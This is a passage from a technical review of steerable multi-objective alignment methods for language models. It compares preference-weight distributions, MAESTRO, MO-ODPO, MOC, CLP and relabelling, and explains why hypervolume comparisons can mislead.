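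LambdaMix also had twice as many trainable parameters (13.2 million versus 6.6 million) because it used two adapters instead of one. Each number is less than 0.2% of the base model, so storage is little reason to prefer prompting at this size.

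## Which preferences should the single model be trained on?

A steerable model learns only from the weightings drawn during training. If the algorithm rarely draws weights near 0.9 and 0.1, few updates correct the model's behaviour there, and its answers depend mostly on what it learned at other weights. Lee and colleagues point out that a model with the best score at every weight would be optimal under any preference distribution. But real models have limited capacity and training time, so the distribution affects which users they serve well.

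### The Dirichlet distribution

Most methods draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. It has one positive parameter αᵢ for each objective (unrelated to the α that sets the KL strength in CLP). The average weight on objective i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. Developers usually give every parameter the same value α, which favours no objective. At α = 1, all weightings are equally likely. Values below 1 make it more likely that one objective gets nearly all the weight, and values above 1 make near-equal weights more likely.

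The table below gives the probabilities for two objectives. Its last column shows the most a model can gain on its training objective by responding to the weights instead of ignoring them, in the locked-car example with β = 0.25.

| α | One weight above 0.9 | Both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | Possible gain from using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.07 |
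| 5 | 0.2% | 47% | 0.02 |

At α = 5, a model loses very little by ignoring the weights. Lowering α to 0.5 makes the incentive to use them five times as large, but the model then trains on far fewer balanced requests.

An even distribution also produces extreme weightings less often as developers add objectives. At α = 1, the chance that some objective gets more than 80% of the weight is 40% with two objectives, 12% with three and 3% with four. A model with four objectives is therefore seldom trained on the weights that suit a user who cares almost entirely about one of them.

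If the KL penalty is adjustable too, developers need a distribution to draw its strength from. Wang and colleagues choose one that makes the reference model's share of the mixture equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With their minimum strength of 0.01, half of the draws are below 0.02. The researchers prefer weak penalties because a strong one mostly keeps the model near the reference.

### How an average can hide neglect

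Suppose a model scores 0.5 on a hard region that contains 10% of the drawn preferences, and 0.7 on the rest. A change in its parameters raises the score by 0.2 on the easy preferences and lowers it by 0.2 on the hard ones. The average rises by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, from 0.68 to 0.84, so training favours the change even though the worst score falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Lee and colleagues give the general rule. If the hard region has probability ε, and the change gains Δ elsewhere and loses Δ there, the average changes by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive whenever ε is below one half. The average can rise even when the gain is smaller than the loss. At ε = 0.1, a gain of 0.03 elsewhere outweighs a loss of 0.2 in the hard region. If the hard region consists of the extreme weights and α = 5, a gain of 0.0004 outweighs the same loss.

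This arithmetic assumes that the model must do worse on some preferences to do better on others. If the network had room to improve on all of them, its average and worst scores would rise together. The best evidence of how often real training forces a trade-off comes from changing the distribution of training preferences.

### No fixed choice works everywhere

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 to summarise Reddit posts with α set to 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Values below 1 tended to make the models more steerable but their trade-offs slightly worse. In a test on news articles, CLP behaved much the same at 0.3 and 1, but the model with weights in its prompt was sensitive to the choice of α. Wang and colleagues recommend α = 1 as a default for CLP and warn that large values can cause collapse.

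Gupta and colleagues got their best results with MO-ODPO at α = 1.0 for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for Reddit summaries. When α was below 1.0, the assistant could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and when α was above 0.7, the summariser gave nearly the same results at every weight.

Lee and colleagues tried α = 0.5, 1 and 5 with their own training method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Setting α to 5, which concentrates training on weights near the centre, gave the best results of the three when trading off harmlessness and helpfulness. But it gave the worst results for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

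| Objectives | Method | Effect of α |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency and summary quality | CLP and prompting | Lower values gave more control but slightly worse trade-offs |
| Factual consistency and summary quality | MO-ODPO | 0.7 worked best; higher values led to a single compromise |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | MO-ODPO | 1.0 worked best; lower values left only the extremes |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Lee and colleagues' method with fixed α | 5 was better than 0.5 or 1 |
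| Humour and helpfulness | Lee and colleagues' method with fixed α | 5 collapsed; 0.5 restored the range |

How strongly the rewards conflict may explain the pattern. Lee and colleagues checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, where 50% would be chance. The models agreed on 26% of pairs for harmlessness and helpfulness, 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for the two summarisation rewards. When both reward models prefer the same response, it wins at every weight, so training on that pair doesn't teach the model how to use the weights. Extreme draws may matter more when such pairs are common. But this is a guess based on three pairs of objectives, and the studies used different models and training methods.

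Tuning α doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, they tried α values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and varied several other settings, but the model remained collapsed. MO-ODPO learns only from which of two responses has the higher weighted score. If the starting model writes two responses that hardly differ on one objective, the same response wins at nearly every weight, whatever distribution the weights are drawn from.

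### Letting training choose the preferences

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' method, adjusts the distribution during training. It adds an adversary, a second update that shifts the distribution towards the weights where the current policy scores worst. The goal is

max over θ of [ min over α of E_{w∼Dir(α)} [J_w(θ)] ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the list of Dirichlet parameters, and J_w(θ) for the expected weighted reward when the model receives the weights w.

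The adversary uses a Dirichlet distribution to spread training over a neighbourhood of weightings. If it picked only the worst weighting, the model would train on one weighting at a time, and the choice could jump whenever another became the worst. MAESTRO keeps each αᵢ between 0.001 and 100, so the distribution can never shrink to a point.

Each iteration has five steps:

1. The algorithm draws a weighting from the current distribution for each of eight prompts, and the model answers them.
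2. It scores the answers on each objective and converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how it compares with the other seven. This keeps a reward with large units from dominating.
3. It takes the weighted sum of these numbers for each answer j, which gives Rⱼ.
4. It updates the Dirichlet parameters.
5. It draws new weightings for 64 prompts from the updated distribution and trains the policy on the ordinary weighted rewards with PPO.

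The update in the fourth step is

αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

gᵢ = average over j of (Rⱼ − b) × (log wⱼᵢ − E[log wᵢ])

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight on objective i for answer j, b is the average of the eight values of Rⱼ, E[log wᵢ] is the expected log-weight under the current distribution, and η is the step size. gᵢ measures whether answers score better or worse than average when objective i has a high weight. If they score worse, gᵢ is negative, αᵢ grows, and later draws put more weight on that objective.

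For example, suppose both parameters start at 1, g is −0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and η = 0.1. The parameters become 1.05 and 0.95, and the average weight on helpfulness rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If the model instead scores worst on balanced requests, both values of g are negative, so both parameters grow and the draws move towards the middle.

However, a low score isn't necessarily a sign of poor training. In the locked-car example with β = 0.25, the best possible policy gets a weighted reward of 0.92 when one objective has all the weight but only 0.64 at equal weights, because the objectives conflict. MAESTRO's adversary would move the draws towards equal weights even if the model had nothing left to learn there. Finding neglected preferences would mean measuring how far each score falls short of the best achievable one, which normally requires training a separate model.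 Lee and colleagues do observe lower scores near equal weights in their experiments, and say the adversary concentrates there.

MAESTRO also acknowledges that the update is a heuristic. The comparison within each batch replaces the true weighted reward, so the fourth step doesn't follow the exact gradient of the objective, and the case for MAESTRO therefore depends on its results.

In the main ablation, Lee and colleagues compared the adversary with the three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO covered the same range as the fixed distribution with α = 5, with a better trade-off at every point. For humour and helpfulness, its advantage was much larger, and none of the fixed distributions covered the hard regions. This shows that one adaptive method can do well on both pairs without a search for α. But the ablation tested only three values of α, and a finer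 search might narrow the gap.

Another ablation replaced the comparison within each batch with ordinary rescaling of each reward to a known range. The results barely changed, so the main advantage of the comparison is that developers don't need to know the ranges beforehand.

If the objectives hardly conflict, no choice of training preferences can create a trade-off between them. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every weight, and even models trained separately for each weight differed only slightly. When a single model's outputs barely change with the weights, developers should therefore check how much separately trained models differ before blaming the preference distribution.

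### Relabelling experience with the preference it achieved

Another way to change what the model learns from is to relabel its experience afterwards. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, introduced by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017 for robots that have to reach a goal. If a robot aims for one spot and ends up at another, the algorithm stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026) extends this to preferences. After each attempt, the method replaces the weights the agent received with the trade-off it achieved.

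Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly walking, hopping and swimming robots. They first had to fix the usual formula, which sets negative rewards to zero before turning them into weights. Energy penalties are always negative, so the relabelled preferences gave them no weight. With the corrected formula, relabelling worsened results in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, improved them in one, and had no clear effect in 16. In the worst case, the average score fell by four standard deviations. With CAPQL, the algorithm that Shianifar and colleagues had extended, relabelling worsened results on five of the nine tasks and improved them on none.

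However, people can't infer a preference from a result the way they can infer a location. Suppose a one-legged robot is given equal weights on speed and saving energy, and falls over after a few dozen steps. The rewards it collected before falling are little guide to how it should balance the two, but relabelling treats their ratio as the user's preference. Many attempts fail in similar ways, so the relabelled weights bunch together. The critic, the network that estimates how good each action is for given weights, then gets almost no training on other weights.

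To measure the damage, Bonin and colleagues find the best weighted score among the trained agent's results for each weighting in a grid. They call the preference a weighting represents abandoned if this score is less than 90% of what training without relabelling achieves. The share of abandoned preferences averaged 69% in the harmed settings. This share tracked the harm much more closely than the number of distinct trade-offs did, because an agent can still offer varied trade-offs while getting worse at everything. But it is calculated from the same final results as the average score, so, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge, it describes the harm without independently explaining it.

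Their evidence for the cause comes from changing the training:

- Less noisy estimates of the achieved trade-off recovered only 7% of the loss on a two-objective hopping task.
- Replacing the original weights with random ones, which keeps them spread out, had no clear effect on the two tasks where they tried it.
- On the hopping task, relabelling half of the experience did no harm. Relabelling three-quarters cost about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of it cost 3.5.

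The last result suggests that a minority of the original preferences is enough to keep the critic useful across the range. Bonin and colleagues' fix is to move each preference only part of the way:

w_used = (1 − λ) × w_requested + λ × w_achieved

With λ = 0.25, mixing a request of (0.5, 0.5) with an achieved trade-off of (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.6, 0.4). The same λ restored 16 of the 19 settings that relabelling had harmed and reduced the share of abandoned preferences in them from 69% to 6%. It also more than doubled the benefit in the one setting where relabelling had helped, but it harmed one of the 16 neutral settings. In most settings, mixing only returned performance to about its level without relabelling, so the results are better evidence that mixing makes relabelling safer than that relabelling is worth using.

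These experiments involved robots with two or three objectives, and most language-model methods don't reuse stored experience in this way. Rewards-in-Context comes closest, because it labels responses with the scores they received. These labels are accurate because a response can achieve a score, just as a robot can reach a location. The model can still lack training examples for some requested scores if few responses in the data received them.

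### Rewarding responses that reveal the preference

Researchers can also penalise collapse directly, without changing the distribution. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's actions at two weightings and adds a penalty unless the KL divergence between them is proportional to the distance between the weightings. A collapsed policy has a divergence of zero, so it is always penalised. But the right amount of change is rarely proportional to that distance. In the locked-car example with β = 0.05, the results should hardly change near equal weights and should change very quickly near 0.75.

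The strength of such a penalty also needs tuning. In *PROMO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, the best setting raised a measure of controllability from 0.803 to 0.879, but no setting was best on every measure.

For language models, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, propose MI-EPO. They had noticed that the rewards of MO-ODPO's responses overlapped heavily across different weights. MI-EPO therefore encourages responses from which an observer could infer the weights. The formal quantity is the mutual information between the response Y and the weights W for a prompt X:

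I(Y; W | X) = H(W | X) − H(W | Y, X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much seeing the response reduces uncertainty about the weights on average. In the locked-car example, if the weight on helpfulness is either 0 or 1, full instructions almost certainly mean that it is 1. The referral is equally likely under either weight, so seeing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

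MI-EPO can't compute this quantity directly, so it uses a comparison. The model writes a response y for weights w, and the algorithm draws a second weighting w′ at random. It then adds this term to the training loss:

−log σ( β_w × [ log(π(y|x, w) / π_ref(y|x, w)) − log(π(y|x, w′) / π_ref(y|x, w′)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β_w sets how sharply the term responds. The loss is small when training has made the response more likely under the weights that produced it than under the others. The algorithm adjusts only the part with w′, so this term makes the response less likely under the wrong weights. A separate DPO loss for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight, teaches the model which responses are good.

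On Alpaca-7B, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, the average weighted reward was 1.01 with MI-EPO and 0.82 with MO-ODPO. MI-EPO also reduced the spread of rewards at a given weighting by about half. The gains were smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the average weighted reward was 0.68 with MI-EPO and 0.64 with MO-ODPO.

Xie, Ban and colleagues describe MI-EPO without the extra term as equivalent to MO-ODPO. But MO-ODPO, as Gupta and colleagues define it, picks one winner by total score, while MI-EPO picks a winner on each objective separately. If the baseline picked winners by total score, this difference could account for some of the gain. Xie, Ban and colleagues also set α to 0.5 in one experiment and 1.0 in the other, so MI-EPO still requires choosing a distribution.

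Rewarding differences for their own sake is risky. Many prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, have the same best answer at every weight, but the extra term still pushes the model to vary its answers with the weights. The term doesn't depend on the rewards, so a phrase that merely signals the weights would satisfy it as well as a real change in priorities. The DPO losses work against this, and a small β_w (0.01 in these experiments) limits the harm.

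### Why the same KL penalty can bind a steerable model harder

Training on many preferences also changes the effect of the KL coefficient, β. If one response's helpfulness reward is higher than another's by β, a helpfulness specialist multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. A steerable model that hasn't yet learned to use the weights can at best match the policy for the average weights. With two objectives and a symmetric distribution of weights, that policy counts helpfulness half as much, so even with β unchanged, the same difference multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

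Lee and colleagues conclude that, to match the specialists, such a model needs a coefficient of β times the average weight, which is β / m for m objectives if the distribution is symmetric. If it isn't, no single coefficient matches every specialist. With average weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, matching one specialist requires 0.7β and matching the other requires 0.3β. MAESTRO's adversary also changes these averages during training.

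The correction is exact only for a model that ignores the reward weights it is given. A model that responds perfectly to them already matches the helpfulness specialist when helpfulness has all the weight, and halving β would push it twice as hard away from the reference policy. Real models are somewhere in between, and different parts of their behaviour may need different corrections.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea by lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 for two objectives and to 0.067 for three, and the fronts improved. This fits the view that their model had learned to use the weights only partly. But in the same runs they also doubled or tripled the target for the total KL divergence, so some of the improvement may have come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

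## Does one steerable model match separately trained models?

With perfect training, a steerable model could at best match a family of separately trained models. Real training is never perfect, so either approach can perform better in an experiment.

The direct test is to train a separate model for each weighting, using the same starting model, data and reward models as the steerable one, and compare each with the steerable model set to the same weights. This takes a lot of compute, so most researchers instead compare their steerable models with blends of specialist models or with other steerable models.

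### One model against eleven

Lee and colleagues ran the fullest direct test. For each of two reward pairs, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, they trained eleven separate Llama 2 7B models on the weighted sum, varying the weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also trained one steerable model for each pair with MAESTRO, their method that writes the weights in the prompt. On the plotted fronts, the steerable model matched or exceeded the eleven separate ones.

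The evidence for this is only visual. The paper's tables of scores leave out the separately trained models, so it gives no number for the size of the lead or how much it varies between training runs. Lee and colleagues point out that the largest shortfall at any tested weighting would give a lower bound on ε, the margin by which one set of parameters fails to serve every preference. They offer the matching fronts as evidence that ε is small, but two fronts can match even if the models behave differently at a given weighting.

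Wherever the single model did better, the separate models must have fallen short of their optimum. They might have done better with other training settings. Lee and colleagues tested this for Bone Soups, the strongest of the blends, at half and five times the original learning rate. MAESTRO still did better at each rate, but they didn't run this test on the eleven separate models.

The difference in cost is much clearer. These are the training times for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using an A100 GPU:

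| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | One steerable model | 8.95 |
| Rewarded Soups | Two specialists | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Two models on mixed rewards | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | One steerable model | 20.12 |
| Panacea | One steerable model | 20.37 |
| Weighted sum | Eleven fixed-weight models | 101.94 |

Each of the eleven models took 9.27 hours to train, about as long as the one MAESTRO run, so MAESTRO saves time only by replacing several runs with one. A developer who needs six trade-offs would cut training time by a factor of about six, but one who needs a single trade-off would save almost nothing. RiC and Panacea also train a single model, but they took more than twice as long as MAESTRO because they need extra stages or extra passes through the data.

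### Results against blends and other steerable models

For the cheaper methods, Lee and colleagues give averages over five random seeds. The first table shows hypervolume.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 8.867 | 1.478 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 6.976 | 1.470 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 5.540 | 0.923 |
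| Panacea | 7.717 | 4.464 | 0.790 |
| RiC | 6.603 | 4.547 | 1.321 |

The second shows the weighted reward at whichever tested preference each method served worst.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
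| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| RiC | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |

MAESTRO clearly did best on the two assistant tasks. Its hypervolume was 12% and 27% higher than that of Bone Soups, and these gaps were much larger than the variation between seeds. Its worst result across preferences was also much better than any rival's. However, Lee and colleagues tested Bone Soups without its final extrapolation step, so the full method may do better than these figures suggest.

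In summarisation, MAESTRO led Bone Soups in hypervolume by only 0.008, which is effectively a tie given the standard deviation of 0.111 between seeds. Its weighted reward averaged 0.604 over all the tested preferences, third behind Panacea (0.670) and Bone Soups (0.645). Its score on its worst preference ranked fourth of five. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two summarisation rewards being almost independent, which leaves little trade-off to learn. Panacea had the best average but also the lowest score on any single preference, because it scored very well on some preferences and badly on others.

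With three objectives, MAESTRO covered a wider region than the blends and RiC. Lee and colleagues make no claim there about separately trained models.

### MOC against five separate models

He and colleagues also trained separate models to compare with MOC, their method that adds a penalty when average rewards stray too far from the requested weights. The base model was again Llama 2 7B. They trained the separate models at only five weightings (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) but tested the other methods at eleven. The hypervolumes were as follows.

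| Objectives | MOC | Five separate models | RiC | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 14.176 | 6.769 | 6.692 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 10.220 | 9.047 | 9.257 | 8.905 |

Eleven results cover more area than five, even if they all lie on the same front. On a straight front, with the reference point at the corner below its two ends, results spaced like these weights would give MOC a 22% advantage for this reason alone. The advantage shrinks as the reference point moves further away. MOC's 13% lead on harmlessness and helpfulness could therefore be due in good part to its larger number of results. Its score for humour and helpfulness is more than double that of the separate models, a gap far too large to explain this way. This suggests that those separate models fell well short of what their objective allowed.

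MOC and the separate models followed the order of the weights equally well. He and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results come in exactly the requested order, and each scored 1 on both pairs.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that MOC's success depends on its extra penalty. Without the penalty, MOC is ordinary training on the weighted sum of rewards, with the weights in the prompt. Removing it lowered hypervolume from 10.905 to 6.334 and Kendall's tau from 0.96 to 0.56. A hypervolume of 6.334 is well below the 9.047 of the separate Llama 2 models. Because the base models differ, this is only a hint that training one model on many weightings may not be enough to match a family of separate models.

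He and colleagues also compared MOC with nine separately trained policies in a version of Fishwood, a fishing and wood-gathering task. MOC's results spread out along the front, while the separate policies mostly ended up doing only one activity. Both activities give equal rewards in this version, so the front is a straight line, and any weight other than 0.5 makes it best to spend all the time on one activity. The separate policies were therefore doing what maximizes their weighted sums. MOC spread out because it had a different goal, set by a penalty that pushes its rewards to be proportional to the weights.

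The other comparisons are even weaker evidence about separate training. MODPO normally needs one model per weighting, but He and colleagues trained it only at equal weights because of the computation required. Its hypervolume of 3.745 is therefore based on one result, while MOC's 10.22 is based on eleven. In the language test with three objectives, MOC was compared only with RiC. MOC's hypervolume was 50.3 and RiC's was 27.6, but MOC's average Kendall's tau fell to 0.66, so it followed the weights less reliably than it had with two objectives.

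### Specialists still win at the ends

Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO, which also puts the weights in the prompt, with two blends of specialists and two other steerable models. They trained no separate models for intermediate weightings. But each specialist is trained separately on a single objective, so the blends allow a direct comparison at the ends of the range, where one objective gets all the weight.

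MO-ODPO's front dominated those of every other method except ODPO Soups, which blends two specialist models, each trained on one reward with the same online form of DPO. Each specialist achieved the highest reward of any method on its own objective, and their blends covered a very wide range. Between the two specialists, MO-ODPO had better trade-offs than the blends. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each specialist doing poorly on the reward it wasn't trained on, which lowers the blend's performance.

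Gemini 1.0 Ultra also compared 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each rival. The two rewards were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, then the reverse. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than its rivals'. The margin was smallest against a model that received the same kind of prompt but was trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison left out more extreme weights, where the specialists were strongest.

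Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their three-reward summarisation test. They measured weighted reward minus the KL penalty at 13 weightings, using T5 models with 220 million parameters. At the three weightings that put everything on one reward, the specialists beat prompting and every version of CLP, the method that mixes copies of some layers. At the other ten, the full version of CLP consistently beat Rewarded Soups.

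However, at those ten weightings CLP was compared with an average of specialist models, not a model trained for the requested trade-off. CLP lost at all three points where it was compared with a model trained for the weights being tested. Its wins in between show that training on many weightings works better than averaging specialists, but they don't show that CLP matches separate training.

The locked-car example suggests why the ends are hardest. Suppose β = 0.25 and a steerable model responds only half as strongly as it should to any departure from equal weights. At a requested helpfulness weight of 1, it follows the best policy for 0.75, and at 0.75 it follows the best policy for 0.625. Its training objective is then 0.041 lower than a perfect fixed-weight model's at a weight of 1, 0.012 lower at 0.75, and the same at 0.5. A model that has only partly learned to respond to the requested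 weights can therefore do very well in the middle of the range and still do worse than separately trained models at the ends.

One study, *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares a steerable model with models trained specifically to weight helpfulness and harmlessness equally, using Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the two rewards, Rewarded Soups scored 0.29 and RiC, the steerable model, scored 0.66. Two methods that trained specifically for equal weights scored higher. GAPO, which adjusts how the objectives' gradients combine, scored 0.75. PLC, the paper's own method, scored 0.89. It reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a judge, ranked the four methods in the same order.

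The training algorithm may account for this gap, because RiC learns by imitating scored responses while GAPO and PLC use reinforcement learning. The result therefore may not hold for steerable models in general. On a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, RiC and GAPO had almost the same average reward, at 0.34 and 0.31, although the judge still preferred GAPO.

### A result that did not carry over

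Lee and colleagues did not reproduce MO-ODPO's wide front when they reimplemented the method on Llama 2 7B. They kept its prompt and its way of building response pairs, and rescaled the rewards as the original does. They tried three learning rates, two KL penalty strengths and several preference distributions, then trained for up to four passes through BeaverTails. Further training improved the rewards slightly, but the results for all the weightings stayed close together.

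Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setup rather than to MO-ODPO. They trained small adapters, whereas they say the original study updated all the parameters of a larger model and trained it for longer. They think the width of the front depends mainly on how readily the starting model already changes its behaviour when the prompt changes.

Some details of the original experiments support this explanation. Gupta and colleagues started from PaLM 2 models that already followed instructions. If they used the whole HH-RLHF dataset, their two passes through it would also total more than 300,000 prompts, compared with about 120,000 in four passes through BeaverTails. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because MO-ODPO also produced a strong front with PaLM 2 XXS, the smaller of the two models tested.

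But the starting model can't be the whole explanation, since MAESTRO produced a wide front from the same Llama 2 base. Xie, Ban and colleagues also saw heavily overlapping rewards when they ran MO-ODPO on Alpaca-7B. So a developer who picks MO-ODPO for its published fronts should check early in training that the new model responds to the reward weights.

### What a shared model gains and loses

Separate models each have to learn from scratch what makes an answer helpful, while a steerable model can share that knowledge across weights. But the steerable model gets far fewer training examples near each weighting. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training prompts, and in one pass a fixed-weight model trains on all of them at its own weighting. If a steerable model's two weights are drawn evenly across their range, only about 3,000 prompts have weights within 0.05 of a given target in the middle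 of that range. The number falls to about 450 with three objectives and about 120 with four.

The steerable model also has fewer trainable parameters. Lee and colleagues gave every method the same adapter settings, so the eleven separate models had eleven adapters in total and MAESTRO had one. If MAESTRO matched them, sharing one adapter across weightings made up for having roughly a tenth of the training at each weighting and an eleventh of the trainable parameters. The estimate of a tenth assumes an even spread of weights, which is a simplification because MAESTRO shifts its training towards the preferences with the lowest scores.

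These drawbacks grow with the number of objectives, so some researchers have avoided using a single model. C-MORL, a reinforcement learning method that Liu, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, trains a population of policies instead. According to Lee and colleagues, it does so because conditioning one policy on the preference scales poorly as the number of objectives grows or as the policy has to take in more information about its situation. Lee and colleagues reply that this conditioning is easier to start with in language models, because a model that follows instructions already changes its behaviour when someone states a preference in the prompt.

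That reply is plausible for two or three objectives, and the language-model tests described here use no more than three. He and colleagues tested MOC on six objectives outside language, in a game where an agent moves down a branching tree to collect one of 64 fruits, each with six nutrient values. MOC's single policy averaged a hypervolume of 15,606, compared with 5,742 for standard reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. One policy can therefore handle six objectives when the problem is small, but a language model has vastly more possible responses, so the concern raised in C-MORL still applies to it.

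### Equal passes or equal computing

Researchers can make a comparison fair in two ways, and the choice can change the result. One is to give every model the same number of passes through the data, as Lee and colleagues did for MAESTRO and the separate models. The eleven separate models therefore received eleven times as much training in total as MAESTRO, which makes a tie more impressive for MAESTRO.

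The other is to give both sides the same total computing. For Lee and colleagues, this would have meant either training MAESTRO for about eleven passes or giving each separate model about 2,700 prompts. They did neither, so we don't know how much further their steerable model could have improved with as much computing as all the separate models used together.

Gupta and colleagues used about as much computing to train MO-ODPO as to train the two specialists combined. They trained MO-ODPO for two passes and each specialist for one. After only one pass, MO-ODPO was much less steerable, at least for summarisation.

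Wang and colleagues ran every method for the same number of training steps. If this means the same number for each specialist, then the three specialists together had three times as much training as CLP. This would make CLP's weaker results at the extreme weights less surprising, but a user who wants only one quality would still get better results from the specialist.

A developer who will offer only one trade-off should compare a single fixed-weight run with a single steerable run. On the MAESTRO figures, the two runs need about the same resources, so the fixed-weight model is the safer choice because all its training goes into the trade-off that people will use. A developer who wants to offer the whole range should compare the resources needed to train the steerable model with the total for a family of fixed-weight models.

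### The tested models are small, and many are old

Most of this evidence comes from models far behind current ones. Llama 2 and PaLM 2 date from 2023. The T5 models in the CLP experiments come from a 2020 family and have at most 3 billion parameters. Newer studies use newer models, but these are still small. For example, *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters for summarisation and 4 billion for an assistant. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that Karouzos and Aletras used for LambdaMix is among the largest in this literature.

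The tasks are also small. Lee et al. and He et al. both limited the assistant's answers to 128 tokens, about 100 words. At that length, a model can satisfy a high weight on harmlessness with a one-line refusal, and it never has to maintain a requested balance through a long explanation or conversation.

Larger models might be easier to steer because they have more capacity and follow instructions better, though tests of prompting at different model sizes have had mixed results. Longer inputs could make steering harder, because an instruction at the start may affect the answer less when more text follows it. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why MAESTRO's lead was widest on BeaverTails, where the prompts are longer than in HH-RLHF. They argue that training the model directly on the rewards kept the instruction effective there. But even in that experiment, no prompt was longer than 512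 tokens.

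## How can comparisons of trade-off curves mislead?

A trade-off curve consists of many results, so to rank methods, researchers usually reduce each curve to one or two numbers, most often hypervolume. The ranking can depend on how they calculate hypervolume, and hypervolume doesn't measure whether a steerable model gives people the trade-off they asked for.

### How hypervolume works

With two objectives, hypervolume is the total area covered by a set of rectangles, one for each result, counting any overlap once. One corner of each rectangle is the result itself, and the opposite corner is a shared reference point with lower scores on both objectives. A dominated result adds no area, because its rectangle lies inside another one. With three objectives, hypervolume is a volume instead of an area.

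The choice of reference point can change which method has the larger hypervolume, which for two rewards is the total area of the rectangles between the reference point and each result, counting overlaps once. Suppose method A produces two results, (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and method B produces only (0.7, 0.7). None of the three dominates another. From a reference point of (0, 0), A's rectangles have an area of 0.2 each and overlap by 0.04, so A's hypervolume is 0.36, below B's 0.49. From (−1, −1), A's rectangles have an area of 2.4 each and overlap by 1.44, so A's hypervolume is 3.36, above B's 2.89. As the reference point moves in a straight line from the first to the second, the ranking flips at about (−0.22, −0.22).

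Moving the reference point farther from the curve adds a strip along two sides of the region, and the length of each strip depends on the method's best score on one objective. A distant reference point therefore favours methods with a very high best score on one objective.

Which method is better depends on how users value the two scores. If they want to maximise a weighted sum, and their weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they average 0.80 with A, by choosing whichever of A's results suits them best, and 0.70 with B. If their satisfaction equals the lower of the two scores, they get 0.2 from A and 0.7 from B.

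Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything users value. When they trained policies to control a simulated dam, one round of training nearly doubled the average benefit to users but raised hypervolume by only 30%. Hypervolume can also rise when users gain nothing. In the locked-car example, full instructions at (1, 0) and refusal at (0, 1) together have a hypervolume of zero, measured from (0, 0). Adding the muddled referral at (0.4, 0.4) raises it to 0.16, although nobody who maximises a weighted sum would choose that response.

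### Where the reference point comes from

Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score on each objective across all the methods they compare, then subtracting a tenth of the range. If A and B are the only methods, the reference point is (0.12, 0.12), and B wins by 0.34 to 0.13. Adding a weak third method whose only result is (−0.5, −0.5) moves the reference point to (−0.65, −0.65) and reverses the ranking, so that A wins by 2.08 to 1.82.

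Such rules are common. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training assistants, uses the lowest scores across all methods and test cases. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) does much the same for several of its benchmarks, with a 1% margin. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable. For example, we can't tell which method is better from MAESTRO's 10.59 and MOC's 10.22 for harmlessness and helpfulness.

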